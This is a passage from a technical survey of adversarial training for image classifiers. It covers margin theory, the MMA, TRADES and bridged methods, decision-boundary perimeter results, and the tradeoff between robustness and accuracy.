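A simpler bound holds for an adversarial version of the perceptron, an old algorithm that updates its weights only on examples it gets wrong. For inputs of length at most 1, it needs at most

$$\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma-\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

updates. If γ is 1, that is 9 updates for a budget of 0.5 and 361 for a budget of 0.9, so a wider guaranteed margin takes longer to reach. Neither result promises the full γ. When Charles and colleagues trained logistic regression on measurements of iris flowers, the margin rose quickly to ε and then grew slowly.

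The gradient updates matter as much as the adversarial examples. Charles and colleagues also considered picking, in each round, any classifier that separates the clean data and all the adversarial examples found so far. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of input values, because this method can keep choosing classifiers that barely separate these points. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* reports a related failure in which the attacker and classifier take turns making their best response to each other and may never settle, even if the classifier is linear.

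Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied the direction the weights converge to under the exponential loss, e^(−m), where m is the output margin. With ℓ2 attacks and ε below γ, adversarial training converges to the same maximum-margin direction as ordinary training, but it can do so faster. After T steps, the error in direction can fall like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many steps.

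This rate requires γ − ε to shrink roughly like 1/√T, so the user has to know γ in advance and set ε just below it, with a gap that suits the planned length of training. With a fixed ε, the same argument gives only a logarithmic rate, which is better than that of ordinary training by a constant factor. Practitioners fix ε without knowing γ, so the constant-factor improvement is more realistic to expect.

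If ε is larger than γ, every boundary leaves at least one training input within the attacker's reach, and the weights stay finite. Li and colleagues show that adversarial training is then equivalent to ordinary training with an explicit penalty on the dual norm of the weights. The equivalence relies on the exponential loss, under which an attack multiplies every example's loss by the same factor, e^(ε‖w‖\_\*).

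Attacks in norms other than ℓ2 change which classifier training converges to, as well as how fast it converges. Training tends towards the classifier with the widest ℓ2 margin around the worst-case altered inputs. In one example, the positive class contains (2, 1) and the negative class contains (−2, −1). Ordinary training ends with weights along (2, 1), and the boundary is 2.24 from each point in ℓ2 and 1.67 in ℓ∞. With ℓ∞ attacks and a budget ε below 1, the weights end along (2 − ε, 1 − ε), and at ε = 0.5 the ℓ∞ distance is 1.75. With ε between 1 and 2, the classifier ignores the second input value and the distance is 2 in both norms, so the ℓ∞ margin is larger than after ordinary training and the ℓ2 margin is slightly smaller. For these other norms, Li and colleagues prove only a logarithmic convergence rate.

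### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Theorists have extended these results to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the scores by a fixed power of that constant. For example, doubling the weights of a three-layer ReLU network without intercepts multiplies its scores by eight. Scaling up the weights alone can therefore raise the output margins, so theorists use a normalised margin, which is the smallest output margin on the training set divided by the length of the weight vector raised to the same power.

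*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) proved that ordinary gradient descent increases a smoothed version of the normalised margin once the training loss is low enough. The weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum. In problems with constraints, these conditions take the place of a zero slope, and points that are not maxima can also satisfy them.

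Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the limit of training on FGSM or PGD examples with ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin of the adversarial examples instead of the clean ones. For deep linear networks on separable data, the product of the weight matrices tends to the maximum-margin direction of the original data.

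A large normalised margin does not guarantee a large distance in input space. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir found settings in which every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the ordinary first-order conditions is vulnerable to small ℓ2 changes in its input, even though robust networks can fit the same training data. Replacing the clean examples with adversarial ones partly solves this problem. If the true worst-case version of every training input has a positive output margin, every training input is more than ε from the boundary. But FGSM and PGD may miss the worst case, so Lyu and Zhu's theorem does not certify any distance.

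### What a fixed budget does to near and far inputs

The linear theory assumes that every training input can be kept at least ε from the boundary. On natural images, this assumption usually fails for some inputs, and a fixed budget then affects examples differently. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) analysed how a training step affects a single example. Suppose the step raises m, the lowest output margin that an attack within the budget can produce. An attack then needs a larger perturbation than before to bring the output margin down to the old value of m.

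If the input margin was larger than ε, then m was positive, and an attack reaches m before it reaches the boundary. The distance to m is therefore a lower bound on the input margin, and training raises this bound. The input margin itself may rise or fall, but it stays above ε.

If the input margin was smaller than ε, then m was negative, and an attack crosses the boundary before the output margin falls to m. The distance to m is then an upper bound on the input margin, and raising an upper bound need not increase the input margin. For example, suppose the output margin is 0.4 − 2δ after the input moves a distance δ in the attack direction. The boundary is 0.2 away, and at ε = 0.5 the output margin is −0.6. If an update changes the output margin to 0.15 − δ, its value at ε = 0.5 rises to −0.35 and the adversarial loss falls, but the boundary is now only 0.15 away.

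Adversarial training directly increases an example's input margin only when the perturbation budget equals that margin. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training therefore gives each example its own budget. It runs PGD on each correctly classified image, then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the predicted class changes. Training lowers the loss at that point, which pushes the boundary away from the image, until the distance between them exceeds a chosen maximum. Misclassified images contribute only their clean loss, which is the loss on the unperturbed image. MMA training also gives some weight to the clean loss of every image, because without it the loss became so flat around the images that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

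Ding and colleagues tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images, estimating each margin after every epoch with a 1,000-step attack. They compared PGD training at ε = 2.5 with MMA training at a maximum distance of 3. Nearly all the margins started close to zero, and both methods increased the average. Under PGD training, some margins grew beyond 2.5, while others stayed near zero. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 under PGD, compared with 20.4% under MMA.

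Many of these images are probably misclassified, since the team's definition gives a misclassified image a margin of zero. The budget is also large compared with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows an ℓ2 change of at most 1.74. A smaller budget would probably result in fewer such images.

### The nearest input and the average input

The maximum-margin results concern the training input closest to the boundary. Wu and Yu found that the average distance can shrink while this smallest distance grows. They trained logistic regression, without attacks, to tell MNIST's 0s from its 1s, which a linear classifier can do perfectly. The smallest margin rose towards that of a support vector machine, as the theory predicts. The average margin dropped sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling after the training error had reached zero.

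A small example makes this less surprising. The positive class has nine inputs at (5, 1) and one at (0, 1), and the negative class is its mirror image through the origin. The first step of gradient descent from zero weights points along the positive class's average input, (4.5, 1), which puts the boundary far from the nine inputs but close to the tenth. Later the tenth input dominates the loss, and the boundary rotates away from it. The table gives ℓ2 distances for logistic regression.

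| Training | Nine inputs | Tenth input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, after one step | 5.10 | 0.22 | 4.61 |
| Ordinary, in the limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial, ε below 1, in the limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2 | 4.83 | 0.50 | 4.40 |

Adversarial training with a small budget reaches the same boundary as ordinary training, with the same reduction in average margin. At ε = 2, no linear classifier can protect the tenth input, and the loss is lowest when the classifier protects the other nine. A budget that is too large for some inputs can therefore produce a high average margin but a low minimum margin, similar to what Ding and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

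Wu and Yu also saw the minimum margin rise and the average margin fall in deeper networks on CIFAR-10 under ordinary training. They then added a term that rewards a larger average margin in the last hidden layer and a penalty that keeps the network's slope near 1. For a convolutional network, this raised the estimated average ℓ2 margin from 0.09 to 0.31, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 78.1%. The slope penalty alone raised the margin to 0.26, so most of the gain came from flattening the function.

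These estimates are rough because the team calculated them from the local bound, using the steepest slope among random nearby points as the Lipschitz constant. For the ordinary network, PGD failed on 36.3% of images at a budget of 0.4. If those images were all more than 0.4 from the boundary, they alone would make the average distance at least 0.145. So either the estimate of 0.09 is too low or PGD missed many adversarial examples. The average also includes misclassified images, for which a large distance is no advantage.

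### Confidence against smoothness

Two networks can have similar robust accuracy for different reasons. In *Bridged Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES. Under a 50-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255, the network correctly classified 53.6% of test images after ordinary adversarial training and 52.1% after TRADES.

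They then measured confidence as the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. After adversarial training, this gap was close to 1 for many clean images. After training with TRADES, it was close to 1 for few images, but the predictions changed less under attack. In terms of the bound on the input margin, adversarial training relied more on separating the scores and TRADES more on flattening the function.

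The probability gap is only a rough guide to distance from the boundary, though, because rescaling the scores changes the gap without moving the boundary. The comparison therefore does not show that adversarial training leaves images further from the boundary than TRADES does. The PGD results are more direct evidence, and they are almost equal for the two methods.

Kim and colleagues traced the lower confidence to the TRADES penalty. If the true class in a two-class problem has a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 after an attack, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.226. The network can reduce it by becoming more confident on the attacked image or less confident on the clean one. Lowering the clean probability to 0.7 cuts the divergence to 0.022 without improving the prediction under attack. With β = 5, the value they used, the total loss drops from 1.24 to 0.46.

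They proved that gradient descent on the penalty has this effect whenever the attack lowers the probability of the true class and raises that of the main competing class. The two terms of the TRADES loss pushed confidence in opposite directions from epoch 3 to epoch 40. The conflict grows with ε, because larger attacks change the probabilities more.

Their remedy, bridged adversarial training, compares the clean image with a point halfway to the attacked image, then compares that point with the attacked image. If the halfway probability in the example is 0.75, the two divergences add up to 0.122, about half the original penalty, so the pressure to lower confidence is weaker.

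| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.7% | 50.9% | 72.4% | 24.2% |
| TRADES | 82.2% | 48.9% | 70.0% | 14.6% |
| Bridged | 84.8% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 25.1% |

TRADES fell furthest behind at the larger budget, as expected from the argument. A smaller β would also weaken the pressure, but TRADES had poor robust accuracy on MNIST at budgets of 0.4 and above even with β = 1, so the size of the penalty cannot be the whole explanation.

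### Which inputs move away from the boundary

Robust accuracy at several budgets shows roughly how large the input margins are on test images, because each figure is an upper estimate of the share of images that are correctly classified and further than that budget from the boundary. The figures below come from Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ attacks, which combined PGD on each network with adversarial examples made for the others. The TRADES network is the one the method's inventors published.

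| Training | Clean | Beyond 4/255 | Beyond 8/255 | Beyond 16/255 | Beyond 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| PGD, ε = 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| PGD, ε rising to 24/255 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| MMA, maximum 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
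| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

PGD training at 8/255 moves images much farther from the boundary than ordinary training does. About two thirds of the images are beyond 4/255 after this training, whereas almost none withstood PGD at that distance in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' ordinarily trained network. However, 38.7% of the test images are correctly classified but lie within 8/255 of the boundary, and another 14.9% are misclassified. Doubling the training budget to 16/255 puts more images beyond 16/255 but fewer beyond 4/255, because images that were already fairly far from the boundary move farther away while others become misclassified.

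PGD training failed completely at a budget of 24/255, with 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Raising the budget gradually over the first 50 epochs prevented this. The analysis of fixed budgets predicts the improvement, because a small early budget is less likely to exceed the examples' margins. The network may also learn the classes more easily before the attack becomes strong.

MMA training did not clearly increase the distance to the boundary for the images closest to it. Compared with PGD training at 8/255, it left slightly fewer test images farther than 4/255 from the boundary, but considerably more beyond 16/255. Its advantage on the training images came from a comparison with PGD at a large budget, and it does leave more images beyond 4/255 than PGD at 16/255 does. TRADES did better than MMA up to 12/255, so choosing a budget for each example is not obviously better than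 penalising changes in the prediction.

Two other comparisons also point to larger margins after adversarial training. In Wu and Yu's tests on a small CIFAR-10 network, PGD training raised the share of images beyond an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 from 37.4% to 61.8%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that rejects an input if its output margin is small compared with the budget times an estimate of the local slope. With one network and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the detector wrongly rejected 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images before PGD training and 32.2% after it. Output margins had therefore grown relative to the slope for most images, either because the scores had moved further apart or because the function had become flatter.

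Adversarial training thus reliably increases input margins, but mainly for images that the network can already classify with some margin. Output margins may shrink at the same time, especially under TRADES. Input margins may not grow for images closer to the boundary than ε, and with a large fixed budget, many of these images stay at the same distance or become misclassified.

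## The length and shape of the decision boundary

An attack can succeed only on inputs within ε of the decision boundary. These inputs form a band along the boundary, and a longer boundary through dense data puts more inputs in that band. For two-class classifiers, this gives an exact formula for what adversarial training penalises. The formula holds for any ε, unlike the gradient penalty, which relies on a linear approximation.

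### Robust error as clean error plus a boundary term

*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) derived the formula for the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The labels are 0 and 1, and A is the region of input space where the classifier predicts 1. The clean risk is the probability of a mistake on an unaltered input, and the adversarial risk is the probability of a mistake after the worst change smaller than ε.

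Consider an input with label 0. Without an attack, the classifier gets it wrong if the input lies inside A. Under attack, the classifier gets it wrong if any part of A lies within ε of the input. An attack therefore adds a mistake only if the input lies outside A but within ε of it. In the same way, an attack adds a mistake on an input with label 1 only if the input lies inside A and within ε of the outside. Averaging over all inputs gives

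$$\text{adversarial risk}=\text{clean risk}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$$

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)=\frac1\varepsilon\Big[P\big(y=0,\ x\notin A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\big)+P\big(y=1,\ x\in A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\big)\Big]$$

Here Aᶜ is everything outside A, and "dist" is the distance in the attacker's norm. Each probability is the share of the data that lies within ε of the boundary on one side and is classified correctly.

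Bungert and colleagues call Per a perimeter because a thin strip along the boundary holds an amount of data roughly proportional to its length times ε, so dividing by ε leaves a length weighted by the density of the data. They call it nonlocal because it depends on data up to ε away from the boundary. If the inputs are spread evenly over a unit square and the two labels are equally likely near the boundary, then at ε = 0.01 a straight boundary of length 1 adds one percentage point to the risk, and a winding boundary of length 3 adds about three.

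Zhang and colleagues split robust error in the same way when they derived TRADES. The perimeter form makes it possible to use mathematical tools developed for studying surfaces and for removing noise from images. If a classifier outputs a score u(x) between 0 and 1, the corresponding penalty is the adversarial total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1_{y=0}\big(\sup_{\text{within }\varepsilon}u-u(x)\big)+\mathbf 1_{y=1}\big(u(x)-\inf_{\text{within }\varepsilon}u\big)\Big]$$

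The symbol **1** is 1 when the label has the stated value and 0 otherwise, so the formula averages how far an attacker can push each score in the wrong direction. It also equals the perimeter of the region where u exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This penalty is convex in u, so minimising the average of |u(x) − y| plus ε times the penalty is a convex problem, and applying a threshold to a solution gives an optimal robust classifier. The problem is convex only when u can be any function, and is not convex in the weights of a network.

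Bungert and colleagues used this structure to prove, under technical conditions, that an optimal robust classifier exists. With ℓ2 attacks, at least one optimal boundary is smooth, even if the most accurate boundary on clean data is ragged.

Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, rewrote the penalty as a maximum over randomised attacks, each of which moves every input to a random point at most ε away. This form also gives the penalty's subgradients, which generalise gradients to functions with corners. Ordinary adversarial training takes the gradient at one worst point, but Danskin's theorem justifies this only if that point is unique. Primal-dual algorithms, which update a function and its worst case together, already solve similar problems in image denoising. Bungert and Schmitt hope to develop one for adversarial training but have not yet done so.

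### An island that disappears

A one-dimensional example shows how the perimeter can change a classifier. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Class 1 has a probability of 0.8 in an interval of width w, well inside this range, and 0.2 everywhere else. The Bayes classifier, which has the highest possible clean accuracy, predicts 1 in the interval and 0 elsewhere, and is right 80% of the time.

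Suppose the attack budget is 0.1. At each end of the island, the strip just outside holds 1% of all inputs, and 80% of those have label 0, so an attack there adds 0.8 percentage points to the risk. The strip just inside adds another 0.8 points. The two ends together add 3.2 points, which raises the Bayes classifier's risk from 20% to an adversarial risk of 23.2% for any island at least 0.2 wide.

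A classifier that predicts 0 everywhere has no boundary, so an attack cannot add any mistakes. But it is wrong on 80% of the island's inputs instead of 20%, which adds 6w percentage points to the clean risk. Predicting 0 everywhere therefore gives the lower adversarial risk when 6w is less than 3.2, or w is below about 0.53.

| Island width | Adversarial risk, island kept | Adversarial risk, island deleted | Best clean accuracy of a robust optimum |
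|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 23.2% | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| 0.5 | 23.2% | 23.0% | 77.0% |
| 0.6 | 23.2% | 23.6% | 80.0% |

At a width of 0.5, deleting the island costs three points of clean accuracy and gains only 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

No other classifier does better than both. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proved that in one dimension, if the data have a density, some optimal robust classifier consists of intervals longer than 2ε with gaps longer than 2ε between them. In this example, extra intervals would only add more ends, so only one interval or none need be considered. Moving an end of the interval by up to 0.1 from the island's true edge leaves the adversarial risk unchanged, and moving it further raises the risk. The risk is unchanged up to 0.1 because the extra clean mistakes exactly replace mistakes that the attack would have caused.

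The robust optimum is therefore not unique when the classifier keeps the island. At w = 0.6, moving both ends outwards by 0.1 leaves the adversarial risk at 23.2% but lowers clean accuracy from 80% to 78.8%. Frank found similar differences in other examples and suggested that choosing carefully among the robust optima could reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

The critical width also depends on how noisy the labels are. If class 1 has probability p on the island and 1 − p elsewhere, the robust optimum deletes islands narrower than

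$$\frac{4p}{2p-1}\,\varepsilon$$

At ε = 0.1, the critical width is 0.4 when the labels are free of noise and 1.2 when p = 0.6. The critical width is proportional to ε, so any given island survives if ε is small enough.

### What happens as the budget shrinks

For very small budgets, the robust boundary is usually a slightly shifted version of the Bayes boundary. In *Adversarial Classification*, García Trillos and Murray (2020) worked out how it moves under ℓ2 attacks as the budget ε increases from zero. Bulges retreat and dents fill in, so the boundary gets shorter and smoother. It also drifts towards regions with less data. It moves little where the class probabilities change sharply across it, because a shift there would misclassify many clean inputs.

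To first order in ε, the boundary moves as it would under an explicit penalty on its length, weighted by the density of the data. García Trillos and Murray proved that, in one dimension and under mild conditions, the moving boundary remains optimal up to some positive ε. Their proof for higher dimensions assumes that the equation for the movement has smooth solutions.

Bungert and Stinson (2022) showed in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* that the nonlocal perimeter tends to a weighted boundary length as ε goes to zero. (For inputs with three or more dimensions, "length" means surface area or its equivalent.) When the two class densities are continuous, the weight at each point is their sum, which is the overall density of the data.

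This limit matters most when several classifiers tie for the highest clean accuracy. For example, in a region where both classes are equally likely, clean accuracy is the same wherever the boundary runs, so ordinary training can produce a tangled boundary. Even a tiny ε breaks the tie, and as ε shrinks, the robust optimum approaches the tied classifier with the shortest weighted boundary, if that boundary is smooth enough.

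The rule is less reliable when the densities jump. In one of Bungert and Stinson's examples, the inputs lie between −2 and 2. Class 0 has density 3/16 below −1, 2/16 from −1 to 1 and zero above 1. Class 1 has densities of zero, 2/16 and 5/16 on the same intervals. Every threshold from −1 to 1 gives the same clean risk. The limiting length is 3/16 at −1 and 4/16 at the other thresholds, which suggests that adversarial training should put the threshold at −1.

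For small positive ε, however, the adversarial risk is (4 + 5ε)/16 with the threshold at −1 and (4 + 4ε)/16 with it at 0. Getting the shorter boundary length requires moving the threshold slightly below −1, which adds more errors on clean inputs than it prevents under attack. The selection rule is therefore safer when the densities are continuous.

### How far the robust boundary can move

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that, within any bounded part of the input space, the distance between the robust and Bayes classifiers is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. This is the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point of one classifier's region lies from the other's region. The theorem covers attacks in any norm.

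The theorem assumes that the class densities are continuous, that their slopes are bounded near the Bayes boundary, and that data can occur everywhere. The difference between the two densities must also grow at least in proportion to distance from the boundary, which rules out ties. The boundary may have corners but not infinitely sharp points. For the better rate under ℓ2 attacks, the boundary's direction must change at a bounded rate. The equivalent condition for ℓ∞ attacks allows some shapes with flat sides, such as cubes.

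The rates differ because clipping a corner adds less clean risk than shrinking a disc by the same small distance. Clipping a corner back by a distance r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which lowers the adversarial risk by an amount proportional to εr. The clipped area is proportional to r², and the difference between the class densities there is proportional to r, so the extra clean risk is proportional to r³. The best r is therefore proportional to √ε. Shrinking a disc's radius by r also lowers the adversarial risk by an amount proportional to εr, but it removes a ring whose area is proportional to r. The density difference is again proportional to r, so the extra clean risk is proportional to r² and the best r is proportional to ε. Morris and colleagues use these two cases to argue that neither rate can be improved.

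The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robust region extends a distance D beyond the Bayes region. Cutting out a ball around its furthest part reduces the clean risk, because class 0 is more common there by an amount at least proportional to D. The new edge adds a penalty proportional to ε divided by the ball's radius. Near a corner, the radius can only be about as large as D, so the cut helps once D is larger than a multiple of √ε. Next to a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed size fits, so the cut helps once D is larger than a multiple of ε. A robust optimum can't be improved in this way, so D can't exceed these thresholds.

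Moving the decision boundary a distance D from the Bayes boundary adds clean risk of order D² at most, because the classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary. Under the theorem's assumptions, clean accuracy therefore falls by at most order ε² for a smooth boundary and order ε for one with corners.

Morris and Murray had earlier shown, in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024), that the robust classifier approaches the Bayes classifier as ε shrinks, at a rate of ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input values. With ten input values and ε = 0.01, this factor is 0.68, while √ε is 0.1. The new rates do not depend on d, although the constants do. For smooth boundaries, the constant grows in proportion to d if the other properties of the data stay fixed.

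Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets, which assumes that both classes can occur throughout a bounded region. When the number of input values, d, is more than two, the √ε bound requires about ε^(−3d/2) examples and the ε bound slightly more than ε^(−2d), ignoring constants and logarithms. At ε = 0.1, that is about 30,000 and one million examples for three input values, but 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ for ten. Morris and colleagues suspect that about ε^(−d) examples should be enough, which is still 10¹⁰ for ten input values. The finite-data theorem therefore gives no practical guarantee for images.

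The theorem also allows the classifier to be any region, so it doesn't conflict with Nakkiran's argument that simple classifiers may be unable to be both robust and accurate.

At a fixed budget, the constant in the bound matters as much as the rate. The proof extends the bound from small budgets to larger ones by making the constant so large that the bound exceeds the size of the region, so the theorem can't rule out deleting an island. The island example breaks the theorem's assumptions because its densities jump, but replacing the jumps with very steep slopes would satisfy them, and deleting the island would still be better at w = 0.5.

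### Sparse gradients in two-layer networks

The results so far let the classifier be any region or function. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the small-budget limit to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Its aim is to explain why adversarial training tends to produce saliency maps with a few strong areas and little elsewhere. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a network's score.

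The training objective is the average clean loss plus ε times the adversarial total variation plus λ times a weight-decay penalty, where ε is the adversarial budget. Let n be the number of examples and m the number of hidden units. As both grow, ε and λ must go to zero at the same rate, and ε must shrink more slowly than (log n)^(3/2)/√n and 1/√m. One valid choice is m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3), which gives ε = 0.01 for a million examples.

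Lunk and colleagues proved that the trained networks then approach, at least along a subsequence, a function with the lowest clean loss that such networks can reach in the limit of infinite width. Among functions that tie for the lowest loss, the limit minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,\rho(x)\,dx\;+\;\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

Here ρ is the density of the data and α is the limit of λ/ε. The Barron semi-norm, [f]_B, is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which an infinitely wide network can represent f. For ℓ∞ attacks, the first term is the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. If f is linear with weights w, the expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, a penalty that can set weights to zero much as the Lasso does.

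They illustrated the effect of the norm with points spread over a square. Inside a smaller central square with sides of length 1, each label is chosen by coin flip. The labels outside the smaller square force the boundary to cross it from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, but the route across doesn't affect the best achievable clean accuracy. Ordinary training produced a winding boundary. Training with ℓ2 attacks produced a roughly diagonal boundary, and training with ℓ∞ attacks produced one with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one non-zero entry.

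The perimeter fully explains the diagonal, which has an ordinary length of 1.41, whereas a route along two sides of the small square has length 2. Under ℓ∞ attacks, both routes have a weighted length of 2, because an ℓ∞ attacker can move further in diagonal directions, which widens the strip along a diagonal boundary. The ℓ∞ penalty is therefore the same for both routes, so something else, such as weight decay or the training algorithm, must have favoured the stretches parallel to the axes here.

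Lunk and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. They measured the sparsity of the gradient on Hoyer's scale, which runs from 0, when all entries have the same magnitude, to 1, when only one is non-zero.

| Training | Hoyer sparsity of input gradients |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with or without weight decay | about 0.12 |
| Adversarial training | 0.20 |
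| Total-variation penalty | 0.22 |

The increase is clear, but these gradients are not very sparse. A list of 3,072 independent random numbers from a normal distribution would score about 0.21 on the same scale.

The pattern also appeared in deeper networks. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, larger ℓ∞ training budgets gave input gradients with smaller ℓ1 norms and higher Hoyer scores. Small budgets lowered the ℓ1 norm considerably while keeping clean accuracy close to its level under ordinary training. Many gradient entries were very close to zero, though few were exactly zero.

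A control experiment supports the link to the attacker's norm. On CIFAR-10, training with ℓ2 attacks also reduced the ℓ1 norm of the gradients, but the Hoyer score hardly changed, falling slightly at larger attack budgets. Stronger weight decay without attacks also had little effect on the score. Because the score ignores the gradient's overall size, ℓ∞ training must have changed the gradient's shape as well as its size.

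### Deep networks and fixed budgets

The perimeter identity applies to any two-class deep network, at any budget, because it depends only on the regions where the network predicts each class. Predicting which regions training will find is harder, because training minimises a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead of the 0–1 loss and uses an attack that may miss the worst case.

Lunk and colleagues' theorem has similar limits. Their objective matches ordinary adversarial training only for certain losses, although the two methods gave similar results in their experiments with cross-entropy. The proof also relies on the Barron semi-norm, which suits networks with one hidden layer. Deeper feedforward networks have no equivalent yet, but the team expects the result to extend to deep residual networks.

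The usual perturbation budgets for images are also far from the small-ε limit. For Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD at 8/255, the boundary term was more than twice the clean error. When the boundary term is this large, reducing it can outweigh many clean mistakes, as in the island example.

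## Why a robust classifier can be less accurate even with unlimited data

The clean accuracy of a trained network depends on its objective, training data, size and training algorithm. To isolate the effect of the objective, suppose the designer knows the data distribution exactly and may choose any function as the classifier. Minimising clean error then gives the Bayes classifier, and minimising robust error gives a robust optimum. If the robust optimum makes more mistakes on clean inputs, more data cannot remove the difference. The island example showed one way this can happen. A more common explanation is that some features help to predict the class but are easy for an attacker to alter.

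### Inputs that no classifier can protect together

Zhang and colleagues based TRADES on the split described in the previous section, where robust error is the sum of natural error (mistakes on clean inputs) and boundary error (correct predictions within ε of the decision boundary). Clean accuracy depends only on natural error, so accuracy and robustness conflict when a classifier can reduce its boundary error only by making more mistakes on clean inputs.

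One illustration of the conflict between robustness and accuracy uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε, so ε = 0.1 gives ten stripes. The labels contain no noise.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always predicts positive | 50% | 0% | 50% |

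The Bayes classifier is always right on clean inputs, but every input is within ε of a stripe of the other class, so an attack always succeeds. The constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs, with or without an attack.

No classifier has a robust error below 50% here. Each input in a negative stripe can be paired with the positive input ε to its right. The attacker can move either input to the point halfway between them. Whatever label the classifier gives that point, it is wrong for one of the pair.

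The same argument applies to any two possible inputs from different classes that lie within 2ε of each other. Robustness can therefore reduce accuracy when an attacker can move inputs from both classes to the same point.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built a distribution in which this overlap comes from many small changes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

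With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An accurate classifier therefore relies mainly on the weak features, although the first feature is far more reliable than any one of them.

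An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can change the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of these features then has the same sign as y only 0.1% of the time. The same attack cannot change the sign of the first feature, which is always +1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this weakness affects every accurate classifier. If ε is at least 2η and p is at least 0.5 but below 1, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

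$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it.

The figure of 19% comes from comparing attacked inputs with clean ones. The first feature is wrong in 5% of clean inputs. If a classifier errs on 1% of all clean inputs, it gets at most a fifth of that 5% wrong, even if all its errors fall there. When an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose first feature is right, the result looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked input right only when it would get the clean one wrong, which happens at most a fifth of the time. Inputs with a correct first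 feature make up 95% of the data, so robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%.

A further theorem applies to a linear support vector machine with weights of fixed length, trained on this distribution when η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Ordinary training on the full distribution gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of p on both clean and attacked inputs for any budget below 1. The ℓ1 penalty described earlier has a similar effect because it removes weight from weak features.

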